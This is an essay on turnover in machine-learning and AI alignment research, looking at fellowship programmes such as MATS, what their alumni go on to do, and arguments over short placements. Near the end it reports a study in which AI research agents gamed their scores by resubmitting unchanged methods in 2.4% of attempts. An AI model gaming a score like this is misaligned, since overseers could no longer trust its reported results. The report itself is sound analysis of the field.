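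Bao and colleagues followed, through 2022, 5,359 people who had published at least one paper at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. For each year in which a researcher published at these conferences, a language model compared the titles and abstracts of the new papers with those of the researcher's earlier ones. The resulting persistence score runs from 0 to 100 and is high for someone who continues with much the same work. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same conference and year.

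After 2012, researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work published more papers but received fewer citations for each. Those who scored ten points higher on persistence published about 0.28 more papers a year and ranked 1.8 percentile points lower in citations. The difference in citations was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. Researchers who had published a lot and those in long-standing teams changed direction less.

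Some of the citation penalty came from persistent researchers working on topics that were going out of fashion. When Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic in the same year, the penalty shrank by about a fifth. They also paired 926 persistent researchers with less persistent ones who had similar records before 2013. The persistent group again published more, but the difference in citations was only about one percentile point and could have been due to chance. The evidence for a gain in output is therefore stronger than that for a loss of impact.

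These results suggest that experience can lose some of its value quickly, which weakens the burden-of-knowledge argument for long careers. In 2014, a specialist in an older method might have needed to relearn part of the field, much as a new student would. But the results compare established researchers who changed direction with others who didn't, so they don't show that newcomers did better than either group. After an initial dip, the researchers who kept publishing worked with a growing share of new collaborators, so some may have learned new skills from colleagues instead of leaving the work to a new generation.

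Many of the 5,359 stopped publishing at the conferences. The number publishing there fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013, partly because the group included people whose first conference paper appeared in 2012 but not those who first published there in 2013. Those who left tended to be more junior, with fewer papers and citations. After Bao and colleagues adjusted for these differences, persistent researchers were no more or less likely to leave than others.

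Bao and colleagues then tested whether the missing people could explain the citation penalty. The penalty grows slightly if those who left are assumed to have kept their earlier citation ranks, and vanishes if they are given a score of zero. Bao and colleagues consider zero unrealistic, since people who stopped publishing at two conferences did not necessarily stop doing useful work, and their earlier papers continued to attract citations. Some may have moved to other conferences or to companies. For those who gave up research altogether, zero is a fair count of what they later contributed, but not a fair estimate of how good their next papers would have been.

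People with very short careers are largely absent even from the main results. A persistence score compares a researcher's work with their earlier work, so anyone who published at the conferences in only one year has no score. This is probably the main reason the full citation analysis includes only 2,739 of the 5,359 researchers. The study also cannot show how much of the shift to deep learning came from people who arrived after 2012. A student who first published at NeurIPS in 2014, wrote two influential papers and then left research would appear in the data only as somebody else's coauthor, if at all.

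## 2018 to 2026: How many people stay in AI alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as people intend. It includes interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute, and AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might work against their users. Most of the available figures cover the wider field of AI safety, which also includes governance and security.

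Many newcomers enter the field through short programmes, so to measure turnover we need to know what they do afterwards. A ten-week fellowship replaces all its fellows with every new cohort, which can make it look as though people leave the field quickly. A fellow who finishes in December and starts a safety job in January is still in the field.

### From one camp to 2,000 fellows a year

AI Safety Camp, apparently the oldest of these programmes, began in 2018. It forms small teams that work on a project with a research mentor. MATS, whose first cohort started in the winter of 2021–22, places fellows with established researchers, including some at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

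Other programmes followed, including ARENA, which teaches technical skills; LASR Labs, which takes 12 to 16 people at a time; and SPAR, which matches mentees with mentors who propose projects. Constellation, a San Francisco Bay Area workspace shared by many safety organisations, runs the Astra Fellowship, and Anthropic runs the Anthropic Fellows Program. Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes, estimates that funders have put at least $70 million into such training.

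Programmes continued to expand in 2026. The Generator Residency, a new programme for generalists, hosted people at Constellation over the summer, and SPAR recruited mentees for the autumn. MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three, with its first autumn cohort starting on 28 September, and added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations.

The programmes ask for very different commitments:

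| Programme | Length | Cohort size | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | A few weeks to a few months | 130 people on 26 projects in 2024 | A research mentor for each team |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | About 30 | Travel and housing, no stipend |
| MATS, main phase | 10 weeks in autumn 2026 | About 120 | One or more mentors, $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, housing, meals and travel |
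| MATS, extension | 6–12 months | 36 in 2024, when it lasted four months | Funding, less frequent mentoring and a research manager |

According to MATS's *Winter 2024*, about 80% of fellows who applied for the extension in recent cohorts got a place. AI Safety Camp has had much less money than MATS, and in 2024 it warned that it would probably close unless donors gave another $21,000.

Fellowships are hard to get into. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made around 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026.

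### How large is the field?

Stephen McAleese estimated in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) that AI safety had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers, 300 of them in technical research. In a 2025 update, the total was 1,100, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as governance and advocacy.

For the update, McAleese used Google and an AI search tool to find organisations, then estimated from their websites how many staff worked on safety. The list has 68 active technical organisations and 45 others. The rise from 400 to 1,100 overstates growth, because the update also raised the estimates for earlier years. The curve McAleese fitted to the technical figures grows by 21% a year.

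The count leaves out some Chinese groups and people who work on safety in organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations, including many university researchers. McAleese listed ten technical safety staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. The list also overcounts. It has 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there guessed that only a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research appears twice, once with ten staff and once with 40.

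Growth alone doesn't show how long people stay, but the count suggests that many of the 2026 fellows will struggle to find a post. If a field of 1,100 people grows by 21%, it adds about 230 posts. If 10% of its workers also leave, another 110 open. That makes about 340 posts, or one for every six or seven fellows expected to finish in 2026. This ratio is rough because some fellows will return to a degree or a previous job, some will take part in two programmes, and universities have posts that McAleese did not count. But fellows also compete for these posts with people who never did a fellowship.

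### What alumni do afterwards

Several programmes nevertheless report that most of their alumni remain in AI safety. The best-documented figures come from MATS, AI Safety Camp and a set of alumni records covering nine fellowships.

| Alumni | People covered | Time since the programme | What counts as staying | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four cohorts | 72 respondents, 46% of alumni | Roughly six months to two years | A job, internship or independent research in alignment | 78% |
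| MATS, 2024 extension | 18 of 36 | About five months | Full-time work on AI safety | 61% |
| AI Safety Camp | 24 respondents, about 10% of those surveyed | Varies | A job or side project in AI safety | 71% |
| Nine fellowships | 647 profiles | Varies, and some people were still taking part | One person's judgement of each profile | About 80% |

The 78% comes from a survey that MATS ran in early to mid 2024. It had 72 respondents and a response rate of 46%, which implies that about 157 alumni were surveyed. Around 56 of the respondents were still in the field. The true share among all those surveyed would be 36% if the roughly 85 people who did not answer had all left, and 90% if they had all stayed. It is probably well inside that range, but below 78% if people who had left were less inclined to answer a survey from their old programme.

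The people counted as staying are also in very different situations. Of the MATS respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and 29% were doing independent research. An independent researcher may have two years of funding or be living on savings between grants. One respondent had applied for safety jobs "for years" and found short-term grants too stressful.

The follow-up of the 2024 extension separates these situations better. MATS heard from 18 people, and its percentages seem to correspond to six independent researchers, four doctoral students, three people at established organisations, one founder of a new safety organisation, one person building skills in industry, and three who were unemployed. So most of the 11 who worked full time on safety must have been doing independent research or a doctorate. Almost all the scholars who filled in an earlier survey had hoped to join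 an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models) and did so. One person joined such a lab, but in a job outside safety.

Retention rates depend heavily on who counts as retained. ARENA, a course for beginners, reported after one round that four of its 33 participants had moved straight into AI safety roles, 24 more were looking for such roles, and two had become less inclined to work in the field. Its retention rate is 12% if we count only those who had found roles and 85% if we include those who were looking.

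MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and reports that between 83% and 100% of respondents from each cohort were at an AI safety organisation (MATS, 2026). Of the 106 respondents in that analysis, 33 were from the summer 2025 cohort or its extension, so they had only just finished or were still taking part. MATS also counts all 18 people from the latest extension as working at a frontier lab and 94% of them as working at a safety organisation, which is hard to believe. It warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound.

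Recruitment material tends to omit the qualifications on such figures. In one notice for its summer 2026 programme, MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In another notice, it limits the same figure to people who graduated before 2025. LASR Labs has claimed that 90% of its alumni went on to work in the field, but Thomas-Walters found this claim only in recruitment posts. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, says 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months but does not define the term. Only two of the 17 programmes in the audit gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

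### People who take a second fellowship

Someone who finishes one fellowship and starts another is still in the field but has not found a lasting position in it. An alumni survey may count this person as a success, and a funder who adds up fellows across programmes will count them twice.

Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* measures how often this happens in the largest set of alumni records, shown in the last row of the table. It covers MATS and eight other fellowships that could lead directly to a job. Of the 647 people profiled, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 must have done both.

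Fellows who did more than one programme more often did MATS after another fellowship and ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, before one. Of 218 MATS fellows, 33 had done another fellowship before and 15 did one afterwards. At ERA, 17 of 84 fellows went on to another programme, about twice as many as had come from one.

The 11% who took another fellowship afterwards probably understates how many eventually will, since some of the 647 were still in their first. Clay thought the figure suggested inefficiency. One reader disagreed because a change of career may take some people six months and others three. Both could be right, since a second fellowship may give someone skills they still lack or just pay the rent while they look for a job, and the records don't show which.

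Clay also made the 80% estimate in the table and calls it "more directional than a conclusion". Clay worked quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. The estimate doesn't rely on alumni surveys, but it could miss people who stopped working on safety and did not update their profiles.

### Is turnover high?

These analyses record where alumni were at one moment, often mixing people who had finished five months earlier with people who had finished years before. None of them shows when each person left the field, so we cannot work out how many leave each year, draw a survival curve or estimate the hazard rate.

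The MATS survey gives a very rough range of possible yearly departure rates. Assuming its alumni had finished 18 months before the survey on average, about 15% left per year if 78% were still in the field, about 7% if 90% were, and almost half if only 36% were. For comparison, 11% of American researchers stop publishing each year in the data of Boothby and colleagues. The MATS rates also count people who never found a way into the field after the program and so did not leave it. Most alumni are newcomers, and in other fields, too, newcomers tend to leave faster than established scientists.

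So the claim that alignment has unusually high turnover has little direct support. Taken at face value, the alumni data suggest moderate losses, but they don't rule out heavy ones.

The closest thing to a study of authors over time is Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned. Two of Arb's directors were alumni of the camp. Arb looked up all 101 participants from three online camps, rather than rely on those who answered a survey. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before, not counting the camp project and any work that followed from it. Eight of the 21 had no earlier research experience in a related field and had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

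This is good evidence about how many people enter the field, but little evidence about how many stay. A participant who wrote a single paper one year after the camp and then became a lawyer would count among the 21. A study of careers might classify the same person as a transient author.

A full cohort of alignment authors would be harder to follow than one of astronomers or chemists. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field where young researchers can train, find funding and publish outside the usual academic channels. In the 2024 MATS survey, the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Someone who writes one conference paper in 2024 and forum posts for the next three years would have a one-year career in Scopus. A database could also miss a real exit, because a researcher who moves from alignment to making models more capable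 may keep publishing at the same machine-learning conferences. A useful study would have to include forum posts and a rule for which papers count as alignment research.

A survey cited in *What happens after we bring people into AI safety?* (2026) gives some reason to expect departures. Of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But the respondents chose to take part, and thinking about leaving is much more common than doing it. The same essay describes someone who arrived at the Generator Residency fairly sure of making a major life change to work in AI safety, burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. It also argues that programmes can easily count applications, completions and job placements, but that someone who leaves a safety job after six months is still counted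 as a successful placement.

Even an accurate retention rate would not show whether a fellowship made people stay. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters suggests that such committed people might have entered the field anyway. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected.

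Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, because the two groups probably had similar prospects. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second were working on safety 18 months later, the programme would have raised participants' chance of doing so by about ten percentage points. Most cohorts are too small for this, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

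Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers sooner. Others objected that a few exceptional fellows may produce most of the benefit, and that the comparison would leave them out because they were never close to rejection. Thomas-Walters answered that those fellows were also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. The comparison would still help a funder decide whether to pay for a larger cohort, since the extra places would go to applicants near the cutoff.

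MATS describes its understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be" in *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September. The new analyst is to set up a system for regularly collecting data on fellows' careers and research, which could eventually show when fellows leave alignment research.

### What happens to the projects

Ten weeks is often too short to finish a piece of research. Fellows in the 2024 extension told MATS that by the end of the main programme they had only begun to build momentum and were far from having publishable results. With the four extra months, about 75% published a paper, a blog post or code. MATS gives two figures for the share who had a paper accepted at a conference or passed by peer reviewers. One is 57% of those who published, or about 43% of all the scholars, and the other is 57% of all the scholars.

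Publication can also come long after a fellowship ends. In the 2025 survey, about 77% of respondents from earlier cohorts had published since MATS, compared with 36% of those from summer 2025 and its extension. The 77% is probably too high for alumni as a whole, because people with a publication to report may be more likely to respond. Kidd says the programme's most important results, such as new organisations and influential research, typically take another six to 18 months. A programme that checks on projects only when the term ends will therefore miss much of what they lead to.

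Many projects seem to continue because the people who started them keep working on them. One MATS alumnus took an idea from the fellowship back to Imperial College London to develop into a doctoral project. At AI Safety Camp, follow-on projects raised about $600,000 in outside grants, according to Arb Research. The median funded project got $20,000 at first, and some received more than $100,000. One camp project led to a new organisation, AI Standards Lab.

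There is much less information about projects whose original researchers move on. A published paper lets somebody else continue the work, but only if they know it exists. During the 2024 extension, new MATS scholars began work that built on a former scholar's research without at first knowing about it. MATS estimated that an early introduction could have saved them several weeks of the ten-week programme. It thought such introductions were feasible when one research manager oversaw both projects but difficult across whole cohorts, and said it also expected mentors to point fellows to earlier work.

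## What turnover in science suggests for alignment fellowships

A field can have a large share of newcomers even if few people leave it. Suppose a field of 100 people loses ten in a year and gains 35. It now has 125 members, 28% of them newcomers. A field that stays at 125 people but replaces 35 of them every year also has 28% newcomers.

If these rates continue and everyone in a field is equally likely to leave, the two fields will have the same share of people at every level of experience. In both, about 37% will have been there for at least three years. A survey of how long people have been in the field therefore cannot distinguish fast growth from rapid departures. Following individuals would reveal the difference, because after three years 73 of every 100 people would remain in the growing field, compared with 37 in the other.

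If the technical workforce in alignment research grows by 21% a year, as McAleese estimated, and 10% of its people leave annually, about a quarter of the workforce will be newcomers. Better retention would do little to change that in the short run, because growth would account for most of the newcomers.

### The case against short placements

The burden-of-knowledge argument applies strongly to a ten-week fellowship. Suppose a fellow needs four weeks to learn the tools and the research question, leaving six for research. If the same person stays for another six months, 32 of the 36 weeks go to research. With a succession of ten-week fellows, only about 22 of those weeks would.

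Fellows seem to lose time this way. Those in the 2024 extension told MATS they had often worked things out by trial and error. Some saw this as a normal part of research, but others wanted more help, for example with storing experimental results and managing software across a team. A new cohort may have to repeat problem-solving that a permanent group can do once.

Short placements also use up mentors' time. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a lack of senior people was a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations prefer to hire people who need little supervision. A mentor who takes four new fellows three times a year would have to introduce 36 people to her work over three years. If the same four fellows stayed for all three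 years, she would have to introduce only those four.

But she would also have trained 36 people instead of four. Whether that is a good use of her time depends on how many of them find work that uses the training. *tilmanr's Shortform* argues for new programmes because existing ones put off some capable people, such as those who can't relocate or don't think the programme is meant for them. One reply was that fellows who find no job afterwards will lose their skills or leave, which wastes the training.

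In a 2023 post, MATS responded to three criticisms of programmes that try to grow the field quickly: that they train more researchers than there are jobs, lead some people into making AI more capable, and bring in too many people who are naive or defer too readily. MATS accepted that these were real concerns. On jobs, it replied that some alumni projects were attracting funding and hiring.

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities. This is weak evidence on the concern about capabilities, because fewer than half of the alumni responded.

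The concern about deference fits March's model, in which newcomers help only while they keep some views of their own. A fellow who adopts all of the mentor's views in the first week can still run useful experiments, but is unlikely to correct the mentor's mistakes.

People disagree about rapid growth largely because they disagree about how much time is left before AI becomes very powerful. MATS says it tries to have as many people as is prudent working on alignment in parallel, but that slower, more careful research would make sense if there were more time. Ten people can test ten ideas at once, but they can't do much to speed up an investigation in which each step depends on the result of the last. That kind of work also suffers most when people leave after a few months.

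### The case for them

The best-supported argument for fellowships is that they help employers judge candidates. The organisations that MATS interviewed trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague who had it, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A ten-week project provides that experience before an employer has to offer a permanent job.

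Some interviewees said that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which could screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Four weeks may show whether someone can work with a team, but judging whether they can choose a good problem takes longer. The two requests conflict only if one placement has to serve both purposes.

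A low-commitment trial is particularly useful when employers are cautious. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews with experienced professionals and with people who hire or support them, describes organisations that would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. It reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and that one senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The interviews can't show how common these experiences are, especially since most of the candidates had responded to an earlier article on the same problem. But they suggest that employers already spend a lot of time on selection, some of which a fellowship could replace.

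The argument that fellows bring new ideas has less direct support. Studies of science link fresh teams and early-career researchers to more original work, but no published study appears to compare fellows' projects with those of permanent alignment researchers. Fellows may also have little room to be original. The technical organisations that MATS interviewed mostly wanted "Iterators", people who quickly run experiments within an established line of research. A programme that selects for Iterators will not necessarily bring in new research directions.

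Former fellows can also take what they learned into companies and government. One respondent to the alumni survey told MATS that they were a postdoc working on other topics but still thought about alignment in their spare time. That person has left alignment research by most definitions, though some of the training may still be useful. The people MATS interviewed in 2025 thought technical knowledge was not enough for government work. They recommended placing fellows directly in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, because much of what matters there is hard to learn from reading. They had no figures on how often former fellows used their training after leaving the field.

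### How alignment research differs from academic science

Many alignment projects are shorter than a doctoral project, so a departure should disrupt the work less. If a fellow leaves after running a planned set of experiments on a language model, a colleague may be able to finish the paper. A biologist who leaves halfway through a four-year study of mice is harder to replace. But many fellows need several more months after the fellowship to get publishable results, so the difference is smaller than the length of a fellowship suggests.

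A fellowship's end date is also known in advance, so a programme can decide on the first day who will take over each project, whereas a laboratory may get only a few weeks' notice when a postdoc resigns. But a whole cohort normally leaves at once, which is the most damaging pattern of turnover unless mentors or other staff stay on.

Publication records are less useful for studying alignment than most sciences, because fellows often publish on forums. People disagree about how much these records would miss. A reader commenting on an article in Transformer objected that most MATS scholars publish at main conferences, but gave no figures. Based on MATS's own figures, a database of conference papers might miss about half of the fellows in the 2024 extension, even though they had extra months to finish their work.

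People who join AI companies may continue in alignment without publishing. MATS distinguishes safety research at these companies from implementation, which means building safety methods into commercial models without making them worse at other tasks. According to its interviews, implementation work cannot be studied outside the companies. A former fellow who does it for ten years could have the same publication record as someone who gave up research. But the companies often fill these jobs with their own engineers, so it would be wrong to assume that most fellows who stop publishing are doing this work.

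Experience may also lose its value faster in alignment. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their ways of working had "completely changed" in three years. When that happens, a team loses less useful knowledge when a researcher leaves, and a newcomer has less to catch up on. This fits the evidence from machine learning, where established researchers had to adapt to deep learning. But some knowledge outlasts particular tools. Interviewees especially valued "research taste", the ability to choose promising questions and drop bad ones, which people usually develop by seeing several projects succeed or fail.

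An early departure probably does less harm to a typical alignment project than to a typical laboratory project. It may not do less harm to the field as a whole, because alignment has few senior people and needs many more. A mature science can lose most of its students and still have enough professors to teach the next group, but in alignment some of today's fellows will have to become mentors within a few years.

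### Remedies for different problems

Programmes could lengthen placements, employ more permanent staff or make handovers between fellows easier, each of which addresses a different problem.

| Remedy | Main problem it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Extensions | Projects stop before they have results | Mentors remain scarce, and each place costs more |
| Permanent research staff | Mentors are scarce, and knowledge leaves with each cohort | Suitable people are hard to hire |
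| Overlapping cohorts | New fellows can't question earlier ones | Overlap helps little if their projects are unrelated |
| Maintained code | Each cohort spends weeks on tools and setup | Code doesn't explain why earlier ideas failed |
| Written hand-overs | Successors repeat earlier work | Writing takes time, and nobody may read the result |

Extensions have the most supporting evidence. Most fellows in the 2024 extension published something, and none dropped out. But these fellows were not typical, because they needed their mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a strong research plan to get in, and MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants. Many would probably have published something without the programme, and there was no comparison group of similar fellows who stopped after ten weeks. Equal shares of fellows said their output had fallen below, met or exceeded their expectations.

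Mentors were less involved during the extension, and research managers took over part of their role. The managers met fellows regularly, helped them plan projects and papers, and gave career advice. Fellows generally found the managers more helpful than during the main programme, although MATS did not measure whether they improved the research.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research managers are particularly hard to find, but that a good one need not be a great researcher. This widens the pool of candidates. The staff of MATS include a research manager who worked as an actuary for ten years and someone who spent 18 years as a senior software developer. Hiring more people like them could relieve mentors of project planning and preserve knowledge of earlier projects, but it would not solve the shortage of people who can judge whether a research idea is good.

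Cohorts already overlap somewhat, because fellows on extensions are often still working when new ones arrive, but the two groups may not meet. In 2024, 45% of extension fellows worked from London, 11% from Berkeley and the rest remotely, which may help explain why some new fellows did not know they were building on a former fellow's project. No one seems to have run a trial of overlapping cohorts in alignment.

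Shared software has already made it easier for fellows to start. Fellows working on interpretability praised TransformerLens, a library for examining language models, and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect has become a popular tool for testing models. MATS has no estimate of how much time these tools save. Maintaining them is also a reason to employ permanent staff, since a fellow who leaves after ten weeks can't fix code that a later update breaks.

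There seems to be no study of written hand-overs between fellows, and the nearest evidence comes from AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of language models. Each agent began every attempt in a fresh session, with only its notes, a survey of the literature and a forum where all five posted their results and code. This is an extreme form of turnover, because after each attempt an agent lost anything it had not written down.

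When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in a test on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, the improvement fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the maximum possible. In another comparison, removing the literature survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, so chance could explain some of the differences. The results also may not carry over to people, who can ask a colleague what a confusing note means and who ignore documents that an agent would read in full. They are a reason to test written records with fellows, but they don't show how much time the records would save.

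### AI systems as junior researchers

The same study raises the larger question of whether programmes will still need fellows for this kind of work. Chen and colleagues used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

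For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

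The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could keep improving theirs. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually due partly to luck. A fairer comparison would let fellows test and revise their ideas for the same 48 hours, or give them several weeks with the same computing budget.

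Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training hardware, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150. Giving an agent a human idea to start from did not improve its results. For problems with good automatic tests, trying many variations of a training method is probably no longer a good reason to recruit a fellow.

Much alignment research doesn't have such tests. The agents could improve a score only because people had already defined the problem and built benchmarks for it. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to check. The agents also needed supervision because they cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The first version of the study was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*,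 and the revised title reflects the study's narrower scope.

The agents did not explore widely by default. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. An AI judge rated the human ideas about as novel as the agents' best methods. When Chen and colleagues told two agents to accept only novel methods, the judge rated their methods as much more novel than the human ideas. The new method did much better in a separate test of power seeking and worse in one of sycophancy. It would therefore be risky to justify fellowships by assuming that people have more original ideas than AI systems do.

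The study came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, as did *A3*, an earlier system for automatically correcting safety failures. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) found that *A3* outperformed simpler methods on problems such as sycophancy and political bias. So fellows are helping to automate part of the work that fellows have done, while still doing the less routine work of designing the system and its tests.

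Employers interviewed by MATS expected the change to continue, with demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical tasks falling within two to five years. They also said that senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they could recognise bad code that juniors accepted. If routine experiments no longer give newcomers a way to develop judgment, programmes will have to teach it more directly. Ten weeks is a short time to do that, which strengthens the case for longer placements.

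### Data that would settle the matter

Programmes could find out fairly cheaply how quickly fellows leave the field. They would need to record each participant's start date and check what that person is doing after 6, 12, 24 and 36 months. They would also need to agree on what counts as leaving, perhaps 12 consecutive months without paid or unpaid work on AI safety. If they recorded unpublished company work, government work and research in other fields as separate categories, readers could apply a stricter or looser definition.

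One large cohort would be enough to tell moderate turnover from high turnover among newcomers. Of 120 fellows who enter the field, about 12 would leave in a year at a 10% exit rate and about 34 at a 28% rate, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Missing answers are a bigger problem, because if 30 people did not reply, the survey could be consistent with either rate. Programmes should therefore check public profiles and ask former mentors about anyone who doesn't respond.

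Estimating turnover for the whole field would also require a count of everyone working in it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that nobody has published a reliable count for 2026.

Programmes would need an experiment to learn whether short placements slow research. They could choose at random which borderline applicants for an extension receive one, then compare how many in each group finish their projects within a year. They could also test hand-overs by requiring a written record and an introductory meeting for half of the projects that a new fellow is due to continue, chosen at random. The simplest outcome to measure would be how many days the new fellow needs to reproduce the previous fellow's main result.
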